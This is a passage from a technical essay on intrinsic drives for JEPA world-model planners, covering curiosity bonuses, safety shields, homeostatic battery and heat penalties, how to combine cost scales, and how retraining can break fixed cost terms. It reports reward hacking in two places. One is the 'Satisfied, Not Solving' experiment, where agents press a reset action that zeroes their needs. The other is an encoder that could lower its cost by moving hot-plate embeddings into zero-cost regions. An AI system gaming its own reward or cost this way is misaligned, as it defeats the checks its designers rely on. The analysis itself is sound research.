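Curiosity is the drive that someone has come nearest to building. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, start from a weakness of ordinary JEPA planners, whose world models predict a single future for each sequence of actions. If a robot has to find a fridge that is out of view, such a model may predict the fridge wherever it stood in the training data. Their world model starts each prediction from random noise, so it can produce several futures for the same actions. The futures agree when recent images settle what the robot will see next, and differ when they don't. The measure of disagreement is

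U = (Var₁ + Var₂ + … + Var_d) / d

where d is how many numbers the embedding contains and Varⱼ is the variance of the j-th number across the predicted futures. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. If the robot turns towards a wall it has just seen, three predictions might be (0.50, 0.20), (0.51, 0.20) and (0.49, 0.20), which gives a U of 0.00005. If it opens a drawer it has never looked into, they might be (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and U is 0.5. The planner favours a high U as well as a small distance to the goal, which gives it a reason to look in the drawer.

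EpicWorldModel improved on LeWorldModel's success rate by up to 22% on tasks where the goal starts out of sight. That figure is for the complete system, including the new world model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the curiosity bonus.

U has a fixed formula and needs no goal, so it could serve as one of LeCun's ICᵢ terms. But it is only one drive, and Feng and colleagues use it to find a goal they have supplied, whereas LeCun intended such a drive to broaden the agent's training data.

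*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) comes closest on safety. Its system considers 8 or 16 candidate action sequences at a time. A JEPA predicts where each would lead over the next two seconds, and small trained networks use the predicted embeddings to estimate task progress and the chances of colliding, getting stuck and failing. The system ranks the candidates by a score based on these estimates. A separate module, the shield, rejects any candidate that breaks a fixed limit for that robot, such as its stopping distance or joint range, and the trained networks cannot override it. If no candidate survives, the robot works down a list of fallbacks that starts with a safe stop and ends with a call for a human operator.

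In simulated multi-step manipulation tasks, the full system's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the shield alone and 3 points higher than with the ranking alone. Zhong and colleagues say the 3-point difference could be chance. They also report that the share of missed collisions fell from 21% to 14% "at matched recall". This is puzzling because recall is the share of collisions caught, so it should have risen by the same amount.

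LeCun's intrinsic cost would be fixed and would also affect how plans are ranked. Zhong and colleagues split these properties between learned risk estimates, which affect the ranking, and a fixed shield, which can only accept or reject a plan. The risk estimates are rather like LeCun's trainable critic, except that they learn from labelled collisions and failures instead of an intrinsic cost. Someone still has to give the robot its goal as an instruction, a picture or a waypoint.

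*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts a safety check around a frozen JEPA instead of giving it a drive. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes a drive that arises without any task objective, a condition most of the other systems do not meet. But that drive adapts, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost must stay fixed, and the experiments did not connect the drive to the general-purpose reasoner that the full design requires.

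### A part that could wait

LeCun gave research groups little reason to start with the drives, because he saw the world model as the main obstacle and left the intrinsic cost off his list of missing parts. He also didn't include the drives among his four original contributions, which were the overall architecture, the hierarchical JEPA, a family of training methods, and a way to plan under uncertainty. He treated intrinsic motivation as something roboticists had already studied. He returned to the agent's design with two co-authors in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), which proposes a controller for the agent's learning that is closer to the configurator than to the intrinsic cost.

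There is also a practical reason to build the world model first. It can learn from recordings without a cost function, but a planner can't use a drive until the world model predicts the states that the drive scores. In the meantime, planners can use the distance to a goal image, which takes almost no work to design because any encoder can provide it. Planners were not yet reliable even at reaching goals. As late as January 2026, Destrade and colleagues described the performance of earlier JEPA planners as "promising yet still limited" in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*.

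That explanation works better for the early years than for late 2026, when other parts of the architecture were advancing quickly. The first question on LeCun's list was whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. In October 2026, a team that included LeCun published one. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each with its own embeddings and each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal picture in large steps. Its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below, and this repeats down to the level that moves the motors.

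They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. A one-level planner succeeded in 18% of trials, while a three-level planner succeeded in 73% and used less computation. Adding a fourth level lowered the rate to 63%. The hierarchy does some of the work that people did for V-JEPA 2-AC when they chose intermediate pictures. But the top level still minimises the squared distance to a supplied goal, and each lower level minimises the distance to its subgoal.

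Zhang and colleagues studied the cost closely and improved its geometry. In one experiment, they planned without the hierarchy and changed only which level's embeddings they used to measure the distance to the goal. With second-level embeddings, success in the maze reached 31%. Their suggestions for future work include goals expressed in words, but not a cost that would apply without a goal.

The hierarchy could even make bodily drives harder to add. In the maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, because leg movements are too fast to predict far ahead. LeCun wanted guardrails at every level, but the top level, where the robot chooses its route, might hold too little information about a leg joint for a term that penalised strain on it to work.

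*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), also from October 2026, developed a different part of the design. LeCun had suggested that a fast policy could give the planner a first guess to improve. LeWAM trains such a policy together with the encoder and the world model, although the policy learns from recorded actions rather than from the planner's results. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as hanging up a tool, its average success rate was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for LeWorldModel. Its cost is again the distance to the goal's embedding, plus a small penalty for straying far from the policy's suggestions. That penalty does not depend directly on the goal picture, but it does not measure the robot's condition either. Another group used the name LeWAM for a separate model that month. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026)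 also minimises the distance to a goal, which it takes from a demonstration.

H-JEPA and Fu and colleagues' LeWAM both improve their actions by following gradients back through the world model, a method that had worked badly in DINO-WM. Its success in these two systems restores some support for LeCun's argument for a differentiable cost. It also means that a drive for these planners should vary smoothly, since one that only switched on or off would give them no gradient to follow.

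### What the benchmarks and the data reward

If Fu and colleagues had added a low-battery term to LeWAM, their tests could not have shown any benefit. In most of them, the goal picture comes from 25 steps later in a recording, and the planner has 50 actions to reach the state it shows. The trial then ends and the simulator sets up another. Any action that serves a drive instead of the goal uses up one of those actions, so a drive could easily lower the score but could hardly raise it. The other benchmarks built on mazes, block pushing and short arm movements have much the same bias.

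The bias is stronger still in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, for which they trained H-JEPA on DROID, the robot-arm recordings also used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. DROID has no simulator, so they scored each plan by how closely it followed the human operator's path, from 0% for an arm that stays still to 100% for a perfect copy. A plan that took a wider path around a hot plate than the operator did would lose points.

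Two of the systems above are exceptions. Feng and colleagues hid the goal, so exploring could improve the success rate, and they built a curiosity term. Zhong and colleagues used missed collisions as their main safety statistic, and they built a collision estimate. This fits the idea that groups build whatever can improve their test results. But methods for measuring uncertainty and filtering out unsafe actions already existed, so these may also have been the easiest drives to attempt, and two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

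The training data impose a further limit, since a planner can only score what its world model predicts. V-JEPA 2-AC's world model received only images, actions and the gripper's state, so it never learned to predict motor forces or temperatures, even if the original recordings contain them. A table-mounted arm on mains power also has no battery to run down. DROID's recordings probably contain few examples of the states that a pain term should penalise, because people operated the arm remotely and an operator will usually stop before anything breaks.

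Zhang and colleagues ran into a more basic problem with these data. Because the room, lighting and objects change between recordings but stay the same within each one, an encoder can predict accurately by representing the room and leaving out the arm. Their ordinary training method produced such an encoder, and its planning score was zero. They solved this by also training a small network to infer the arm's action from two successive embeddings, which forced the embeddings to include the arm. Before that fix, a bodily drive would have had no information about the arm to use. Even afterwards, the embeddings only had to represent how the arm moved, not necessarily how hard it was pressing on something.

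### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun's own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, should now have the strongest incentive to build the module. Fortune (2025) reported that he began talks to raise money for it at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, less than a month after announcing his departure from Meta. The company was to develop world models, with LeCun as executive chairman. H-JEPA lists AMI Labs as an affiliation for all five of its authors.

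On its home page, AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". It names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among its intended applications. In a Paris talk he gave while still at Meta, LeCun also called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

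The home page does not describe any guardrail or explain how the planner would respect one. The searches found no cost design from the company, and the planner in H-JEPA minimises only goal and subgoal distances. AMI Labs may have unpublished work, since a young company might well keep a useful cost function private. Engineers usually use "subject to" to introduce a strict constraint. If the company means the phrase literally, its guardrails may resemble Zhong and colleagues' shield more than the terms in the 2022 intrinsic cost.

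### Low priority or inability?

The simplest drives are missing along with the difficult ones, which is evidence that intrinsic costs have been a low priority. A low-battery term only has to read one number from the robot's power system and compare it with a threshold, so lack of knowledge can't explain why nobody has put one into a JEPA planner. Lack of knowledge could still explain why there is no term for joy in nearby humans, since the missing battery term doesn't show whether anyone knows how to build that one.

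Failed attempts would be the most direct evidence that research groups can't build an intrinsic cost, but none turned up for bodily or social drives. Their absence is only weak evidence that the task is feasible, because researchers often don't publish failures and may not have tried. A team could test feasibility better by adding one drive to a planner that already works, then changing the task, the robot and the encoder without changing the drive's definition. If the drive kept working, the lack of a module would look like an engineering delay. If the team had to rewrite the drive after every change, more effort of the same kind would probably not be enough to build one.

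A different benchmark would also help to separate the explanations. A robot could work for a week in an occupied building, taking tasks from several people there, without anyone resetting or charging it. The score would include completed tasks, the robot's condition, and any harm to people or property. If research groups have left out drives because they had other priorities, they should start adding them soon after such a score exists, much as Feng and colleagues added curiosity when the goal was hidden. If groups competed on the benchmark for years and still wrote new rules for each building, the better explanation would be that they can't build an intrinsic cost.

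AMI Labs may provide a similar test without intending to. A hospital or a factory will ask what stops the machine from hurting someone, and by then the company will have the money and a reason to answer. If it uses an external shield, the result will be hard to interpret, since an engineer who knew how to write the intrinsic cost might still prefer a hard limit for safety. How the company handles curiosity, energy use and social behaviour would be more revealing, because a shield can only forbid actions, not give a robot goals.

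## Which drives could be written as formulas today?

Researchers outside the JEPA field have written formulas for several of LeCun's drives, some to explain animal behaviour and others to keep walking robots from overheating. Energy, heat and force are the easiest to write as formulas because a robot can carry a sensor for each. The agent can calculate curiosity from its world model, so that drive doesn't need a sensor.

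### Energy as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a formula that covers any bodily need. Their theory starts from quantities that an animal's body has to keep near an ideal value, or set point, such as temperature or blood glucose. If h₁ to h_N are the present values and h₁* to h_N* the set points, the drive is

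D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises and how the needs affect one another. When both are 2, D is the straight-line distance from the set point. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive that follows it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Food therefore rewards a hungry animal, but it punishes one that has eaten enough, because it pushes the body past the set point.

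In an invented example, a delivery robot has a set point of 80% charge and a battery at 50%. One step of charging adds 15 points and one step of work uses 5. The robot has to do two steps of each and can start with either.

| Order | Charge after each step | Distance from 80% | Total distance | Total reward | Total reward, each step counting 0.9 times the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge first | 65, 80, 75, 70 | 15, 0, 5, 10 | 30 | 20 | 20.8 |
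| Work first | 45, 40, 55, 70 | 35, 40, 25, 10 | 110 | 20 | 13.6 |

Both orders earn a total reward of 20, the starting drive of 30 minus the final drive of 10, because the gains and losses along the way cancel out. A robot that maximised this total would therefore have no reason to avoid running down to 40%. Keramati and Gutkin fix this by discounting later rewards so that they count for less, as in the last column. They prove that maximising discounted reward also minimises an agent's discounted distance from the set point.

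LeCun's planner can solve the problem more simply because it adds up the costs of all the predicted states. It can use D itself as one of the ICᵢ and compare 30 with 110. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) likewise treats the drive as the cost function when an agent knows how its body and surroundings behave. It also describes an agent that can predict its own body but not the outside world, much as people can predict when they will be hungry. The reduction in drive may still be the better signal for agents that learn by trial and error. It performed best among the rewards compared in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021).

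A battery also needs a one-sided formula, such as max(0, 80 − charge), since a full battery is not as bad as one at 60%. A harder problem is that the drive depends on an estimate of what an action will do to the body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. A robot with a poor model of its battery could similarly keep planning trips to a charging dock that had lost power.

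*Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot that used temperature and charge sensors to balance two needs. A decision component that drew on the robot's past experience balanced them consistently better than a simple threshold did. So although a threshold is enough to define a battery drive, a robot may need more than that to manage the drive well.

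### An agent that plans to stay alive

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans around its bodily needs. The agent uses active inference, which means it chooses actions that it expects to bring its observations into line with fixed preferences. It lives on a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Hunger and thirst each worsen by one level per step and can kill it. A third need, for air, worsens while the agent stands on water and recovers elsewhere, but is never fatal.

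The agent has a built-in model of how its body changes and a fixed preference for satisfying every need. Its planner considers every sequence of three actions. Its bodily senses are noisy, and it must divide limited precision among four channels, one of which carries no information about any need. If it divides the precision equally, each reading is right 65% of the time. It can instead raise the accuracy of the reading for its most urgent need to 90%, which lowers the accuracy of the others to about 57%.

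Grimbly and colleagues ran trials of 60 steps on 11 layouts. The agent that concentrated on its most urgent need survived 41.4% of them, compared with 19.9% for the agent that shared its precision equally. Even a planner with a perfect model survived only about 66%, so the task was hard. When the researchers withheld the sharper readings from the planner but still used them to update the agent's beliefs, about half the benefit disappeared. These results show that fixed bodily preferences and a planner can work together in a small world. However, this agent did not have to find food in a camera image, and all its needs had the same six levels, so the researchers did not have to convert between percentages and degrees.

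A drive that can be written as a formula can still fail when an agent learns from it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs that grew over time. The agents could relieve them by seeing new views, picking up a key and opening a door. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. The agents received the reduction in drive as a reward, plus a reward for completing the task. Some could also take an action that set all three needs to zero.

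In a task where agents had to unlock a door and reach a goal, they succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but only 2 of 80 with it. Giving up on the task was not the best strategy, because the needs could never yield more than 0.75 in total, and some route to the goal yielded more on every layout Metoyer checked. The best strategy was to press reset once or twice and still finish. PPO, the standard trial-and-error algorithm that trained the agents, failed to find that strategy, and their actions stayed close to random. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents solved the task in every run.

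A planner that accurately predicted the consequences of its actions would avoid this failure, because it would calculate that finishing scores better. It would still press reset, so a designer would have to keep the battery gauge out of the robot's reach.

### Heat, force and posture

Legged robots often stop because one motor has overheated, long before the battery is empty. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve joint motors that shuts down when any of them reaches about 86 °C. The robot measures all twelve temperatures, but penalising high ones would hardly help the learning algorithm tell a good gait from a bad one, because an extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, and a training episode lasts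 only seconds.

The same 10 watts raises the temperature the motor would eventually settle at by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalise the settling temperature, which they calculate from the torque and speed of each joint over roughly the last second. The calculation uses a model of how heat flows between the motors, the robot's body and the air. They fitted the model to two recordings of one robot, each over four hours long. On other recordings, including some from a second Go2, its average error was below 1 °C.

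To turn the settling temperatures T₁ to T₁₂ into a penalty, they first put them on a common scale and then combine them:

xᵢ = max(0, (Tᵢ − 40) / 40)

penalty = ((x₁²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12)^(1/20)

A motor that will settle at 40 °C or below scores 0, and one that will settle at 80 °C scores 1. The large exponent makes the result a "soft maximum", which depends mostly on the hottest motors. Suppose one gait would bring a single motor to 80 °C and leave the others below 40 °C, and a second would bring all twelve to 60 °C. The average score is 0.08 for the first gait and 0.5 for the second, so minimising the average would select the first, which nearly shuts the robot down. The soft maximum is 0.88 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so minimising it would select the second.

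Ségas and colleagues added this penalty to the reward for a walking policy. With the penalty, the robot carried 5 kg at one metre per second for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out. Without it, the robot overheated after 19 minutes, even though the room was cooler. This compares one run of each policy, but a ninefold difference is unlikely to be chance.

Their heat term required a lot of manual design. The team chose six numbers: the two ends of the temperature scale, the exponent, the averaging time, an assumed room temperature and the weight of the penalty. The settling temperatures depend on another 19 numbers that describe the robot's electrical and thermal behaviour. The team also used the commanded speed in the formula instead of the measured speed. Faster movement cools the motors in the heat model, so the policy might otherwise have earned more reward by ignoring its speed command.

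With a weight of 0.1, the penalty did less to cool the hottest motor than an ordinary torque penalty. At 0.3, the robot followed speed commands less accurately on several kinds of terrain. The team settled on 0.2, which still increased speed errors on stairs by 18–19%.

Heat was one of several terms in the reward, most of which came from DreamWaQ, an earlier walking controller, with their weights unchanged. Ségas and colleagues report that the heat term made three others unnecessary. Two were indirect measures of heating. The third rewarded the robot for holding its body at a certain height. Supporting its weight on straighter legs puts less torque on the lower joints, so the robot stood tall without that term. LeCun's list includes a drive for standing up, and this result suggests that a designer could sometimes omit such a drive and let the posture follow from a simpler one.

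Force is easy to measure, because the Go2 estimates the torque at each joint from its motor current. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared torques. Ségas and colleagues compared this penalty with their heat term and found that the policy no longer learned to walk on all terrains when the penalty's weight exceeded 0.0003. Standing and walking need torque, so a strong enough penalty on all torque interferes with both.

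A pain term should penalise overload instead. It could compare the measured torque with the torque that the movement should have required, since a large excess suggests that the robot is pushing against something. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that might have benefited from such a term. Its wheels became entangled with another robot's, and its motors kept pushing and heating up until it came free.

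All these walking rewards are computed during training, in a simulator where the program can read every torque directly. The finished policy acts without computing a cost, much like a habit in LeCun's Mode-1. A planner could reuse the formulas and the heat model, but it would have to predict the torques its candidate actions would produce.

### Curiosity and the television problem

The simplest measure of curiosity is the world model's prediction error, the distance between the embedding it predicted and the one the encoder produced from the next camera image. A large error means the agent has found something it doesn't yet understand. But the agent can calculate the error only after it acts and receives the new image. A planner has to score places the agent has not yet visited, so it needs a forecast of how much the agent would learn there.

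Ensemble disagreement provides one. The designer trains several world models that differ in their random starting points or training samples, and gives each the same imagined action. If embeddings have d numbers, the disagreement is

V = Var(first number) + … + Var(d-th number)

where each variance is taken across the models' predictions. Models tend to agree about familiar situations, because the same data have corrected all of them, and to disagree about unfamiliar ones.

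Prediction error has a well-known weakness as a drive, because surprises unrelated to the task can distract the agent. Metoyer describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave a curious agent an action that changed the channel. The television constantly surprised the agent and drastically slowed its learning of the actual task, although the agent sometimes succeeded in the end.

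A drive based on disagreement among several models should be less vulnerable to randomness than one based on prediction error. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, the best single prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. Three models might start by predicting 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which have a variance of 0.06. As they learn that the screen is random, their predictions might move to 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the variance would fall almost to zero.

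The curiosity term in EpicWorldModel probably lacks this protection. It measures the spread of futures produced by one model, and a model that had learned the screen's behaviour correctly would still produce both 0s and 1s. A JEPA encoder may help by leaving unpredictable details out of the embedding, but not if those details matter to the agent.

Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, a theoretical paper from July, compare the costs of JEPA planners with the quantity that an active-inference agent minimises. That quantity includes the distance to a goal, which JEPA planners already use. It also gives credit for two benefits of exploration. One is how much the agent would learn about the workings of the world, which ensemble disagreement approximates. The other is the value of exploring future states:

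value of a plan's future states = h(Z) − c

Here Z is the future embedding under the plan, h is its entropy, a measure of how widely the possibilities spread, and c is a constant that stands for sensor noise. Arnez and Gomez-Villa find that no current JEPA world model computes this value. EpicWorldModel's curiosity term may be a partial exception, since the variance of the predicted futures is a rough measure of the same spread. Arnez and Gomez-Villa report no experiments, so it is unknown whether the missing term would improve a planner. Because c is the same everywhere, the term could also attract an agent to a screen showing random pictures if the encoder preserved them.

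The signs in their comparison conflict. In the active-inference formula, disagreement between models lowers a plan's cost, so the agent seeks it out. They equate this with an uncertainty penalty that they attribute to PLDM, but a penalty would raise the cost. A designer could have both by rewarding disagreement about the surroundings and penalising disagreement about the body. The robot would then open an unfamiliar drawer unless its models disagreed about whether the drawer would jam its gripper.

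LeCun's drive for actions with observable effects is close to empowerment, which *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* lists with curiosity and novelty as a source of internal reward. A crude version would measure the difference between the embedding predicted after an action and the one predicted if the robot did nothing. Any JEPA whose training data included idle periods could calculate this today, but the formula would also reward destructive actions with large effects, such as knocking over a shelf.

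### A minimal module

A team could combine the bodily terms and curiosity into a small intrinsic cost with existing methods:

1. Sensors report the battery charge, motor temperatures and joint torques as a short list of numbers, b[t].
2. A body model predicts how an action will change them: b[t+1] = Body(b[t], s[t], a[t]). It needs the embedding s[t] as well, because lifting a full box takes more torque than lifting an empty one.
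3. For each imagined action sequence, the world model predicts the embeddings and the body model predicts the sensor readings.
4. Fixed formulas turn the predicted readings into costs.
5. The planner adds the weighted costs to the goal distance, then searches and replans as usual.

The total cost of a plan would be

F = w × goal distance + Σ (u₁ × charge + u₂ × heat + u₃ × force − u₄ × curiosity)

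with the sum running over the steps of the plan. The formulas might look like this:

| Term | Sensor | Fixed formula | What the planner must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Battery gauge | max(0, (80 − charge) / 80) | Charge after each action |
| Heat | Motor thermometers, to fit and check the heat model | Soft maximum of settling temperatures, as in Ségas and colleagues | Torque and speed of each joint |
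| Force | Motor current | Largest torque beyond what the movement requires, divided by the joint's limit | Torque, including from contact |
| Curiosity | None | Disagreement V between world models | Next embedding, from each model |

Without a goal image, the first part of F disappears, but the rest could still send the robot to its charger or into an unexplored room. The remainder would therefore be an intrinsic cost in LeCun's sense, though it would cover only a small part of his list.

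The largest missing part is the body model, since neither DINO-WM nor V-JEPA 2-AC predicts battery charge, motor temperature or contact force. V-JEPA 2-AC's actions are gripper displacements, which give little information about torque unless the model knows what the arm is touching. To build a body model, a team would need recordings that combine camera images and actions with all the relevant bodily readings. Ségas and colleagues have published 48 hours of motor temperatures, torques and electrical measurements, but the data they list do not include images.

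Another obstacle is that the planner looks only a few seconds ahead, and charging barely changes the battery level in that time. Settling temperatures solve this problem for heat because they summarise the distant consequences of what the robot is doing now. For energy, a designer could use the charge the robot would have left on reaching the nearest charger, which requires a map and an estimate of the energy needed to get there. LeCun proposes the trainable critic as a general solution.

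### Adding up different scales

Degrees, percentages and newton-metres can't be added directly. Designers usually convert each reading to a scale on which 0 means comfortable and 1 means close to failure, as Ségas and colleagues do for heat. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines an energy deficit and time pressure in this way, with a weight for each. But a common scale doesn't settle how to combine the scores. Suppose plan A leaves charge, heat and force at 0.3 each, while plan B leaves heat at 0.8 and the other two at 0. With equal weights, plan B has the lower total, 0.8 against 0.9, even though its heat is much closer to failure than any reading in plan A.

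| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.80 | B |
| Straight-line distance, as in Keramati and Gutkin with n = m = 2 | 0.52 | 0.80 | A |
| Soft maximum with exponent 20 | 0.30 | 0.76 | A |
| Most urgent need only | 0.30 | 0.80 | A |

An agent that minimizes LeCun's weighted sum would accept one near-emergency to avoid three mild discomforts, which is probably the wrong choice for a machine that stops when any one part fails. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) instead acts only on the most urgent of thirst, hunger and curiosity. But under this rule, if a faulty thermometer kept a robot's temperature drive at an urgency of 0.9, the robot would have no reason to charge until its battery was nearly flat.

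Keramati and Gutkin's formula lies between these extremes. If a robot is 30 points short of charge and its temperature is at the set point, a full recharge reduces the drive from 30 to 0. If the robot is also 40 points too hot, the drive is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the same recharge reduces it only to 40, so the recharge is worth 10 instead of 30. Keramati and Gutkin regard this as realistic, since hunger suppresses many other motives in animals. LeCun's equations could accommodate the formula if one ICᵢ covered the whole body instead of a single need.

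The task cost is harder to put on the same scale because goal distance has no physical unit. If every number in the predicted embedding differed from the goal by 0.01, V-JEPA 2-AC's cost would be about 3,600 and DINO-WM's about 7.5, because the two systems use different embeddings and formulas. A heat cost of 1 would hardly affect V-JEPA 2-AC's choice, even if a motor were close to shutdown. Curiosity has a similar problem, since disagreement is also measured in embedding units and shrinks as the models learn.

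A designer could divide the goal distance by its value at the start of the task, so that every task began with a cost of 1. But if embedding distance were proportional to physical distance, one metre of progress would then reduce the cost by about 1 on a one-metre task and by about 0.1 on a ten-metre task. The robot would tolerate ten times as much heat to cover a metre on the shorter task.

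## How can a fixed cost read a representation that is learned?

The bodily terms in the minimal module get their numbers from a battery gauge, thermometers and motor currents. A robot has no such instrument for a fire across the room or a person in pain. It can detect these only through its camera, so a cost term for them has to be computed from the embedding, which is the input to every term in LeCun's equations. But training determines what each number in an embedding represents, and later training can change it. The cost function must stay fixed, so it may apply an old rule to numbers that now represent something else.

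Steven Byrnes raised this problem in the comments under his post on LeCun's paper. In the post, he imagines an intrinsic cost that scores frames of video. A reader objected that in LeCun's design the module receives variables from the perception module and the world model, not raw sensor data. Byrnes replied that he had thought of this but left it out because he wasn't sure which interpretation was right. He then asked how the module could be immutable if learning kept changing its inputs, and said he was confused about how it was supposed to work, but the commenters moved on to other matters.

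### A heat term that stops working

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, and that after a first round of training the first number happens to rise with the heat near the robot's gripper. A designer writes

IC(s) = max(0, s₁ − 0.5)

where s₁ is the first number. Next to a hot plate, the robot's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), and the cost is 0.4.

The encoder then trains on new recordings, and the embedding space rotates by 90 degrees, so every (x, y) becomes (−y, x). This rotation need not raise the training error, because the distance between a predicted and a real embedding stays the same if the predictor's outputs rotate too. The hot plate's embedding is now (−0.2, 0.9), so its cost is max(0, −0.7) = 0. The embedding of a cool, harmless state moves from (0.1, −0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and its cost is now 0.4. The robot would avoid the harmless state and ignore the hot plate, although nobody had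 changed the cost function.

The trainable critic learns from these costs, so it would then learn that hot plates are harmless. If the agent's memory stored embeddings instead of images, its older entries would also be in the old coordinates.

Retraining could even make the heat term fail systematically. LeCun wants the cost's gradient to flow back through the perception module for learning as well as planning. An encoder trained on this gradient could lower the cost by moving the hot plate's embedding to a region where the heat term is zero. An immutable intrinsic cost would not prevent this, because changing a function's input can have the same effect as changing the function. A designer would have to let the planner use the gradient to choose actions but keep the gradient from training the encoder.

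### Why a goal picture escapes the problem

A goal image goes through the same encoder as the current camera image, so if retraining rotates the embedding space, both embeddings rotate. A goal embedded at (0.3, 0.6) before retraining would have different coordinates afterward.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at the hot plate | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.9) |
| Goal image | (0.3, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.3) |
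| Heat cost | 0.4 | 0 |
| L2 distance to the goal | 0.72 | 0.72 |

This works for any rotation or reflection Q, in any number of dimensions, because such a change preserves lengths:

‖Qs − Qg‖ = ‖Q(s − g)‖ = ‖s − g‖

The planner has to keep the goal as an image and encode it again after each update. If it had stored the old embedding (0.3, 0.6), it would now calculate a distance of 0.58.

The equality is exact only for the L2 distance. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the L1 distance, which in this example would fall from 1.0 to 0.85 if the space rotated by 45 degrees. Retraining can also stretch or bend the space, which would change both distances. But a state with the same embedding as the goal image has a distance of zero whatever the encoder has learned, while the heat term has no value that is guaranteed in this way.

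The curiosity term in the minimal module has the same advantage as goal distance. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change its sum of variances, as long as the models share an encoder. Both terms compare embeddings with other embeddings, whereas the heat term compares one coordinate of an embedding with a threshold that a person chose for it.

This gives a technical reason why research groups could use goal images immediately, and why curiosity was the easiest drive to add. A hardwired term for a visible danger would have needed extra work for every new encoder. This doesn't explain why the battery term is missing, since that term could have used a gauge.

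### When an embedding matches the world

The heat term would be easier to maintain if retraining could at most rotate the space. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this holds under certain conditions. LeJEPA, a training method Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pulls together the embeddings of two related views, such as nearby video frames. To prevent collapse, it also makes the embeddings as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in every direction.

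The proof assumes that a list of true variables, z, describes the world. These might be positions, joint angles or temperatures. The encoder receives only images, which depend on the variables in some complicated way. Klindt and colleagues make three general assumptions:

1. The variables are independent of one another, and each changes independently of the rest.
2. Their overall distribution is the same in both views.
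3. A variable's next value depends on its present value plus random noise, and the noise does not depend on the present value.

For the main theorem, they also assume that each variable follows a bell curve and changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the old value persists. The embedding must contain as many numbers as there are true variables. Under these conditions, the training error reaches its minimum only if the embedding equals Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

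The proof relies on distorted features being harder to predict. Any function of Gaussian variables can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9. A feature with half its variance in the linear part and half in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855, so its training error is higher. The best embedding is therefore linear, and requiring equal spread rules out stretching.

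If an encoder recovers heat and position only up to a rotation, a cost designer still has to find out which direction represents heat. When heat is 0.9 and position is 0.2, the encoder may produce (0.9, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.9), or (0.49, 0.78). In the last pair, each number mixes heat and position. All three pairs contain the same information and give the same distances between states, so the designer can't identify the heat direction from them alone.

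### What the planning theorem covers

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, for costs that do not change when the space rotates, planning with such embeddings gives the same actions and total cost as planning with the true variables. Distance to the goal is one such cost, because the goal rotates along with the state. Arnez and Gomez-Villa describe Klindt and colleagues' recovery result as the precondition for distances between embeddings to be physically meaningful.

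Rotating the embedding can change the heat term. A cost that depends on a single state and is unaffected by every rotation can depend only on the embedding's distance from the origin, which measures how unusual the state is overall. Such a cost would be the same for a robot with a heat of 0.9 and a position of 0.2 as for one with a heat of 0.2 and a position of 0.9.

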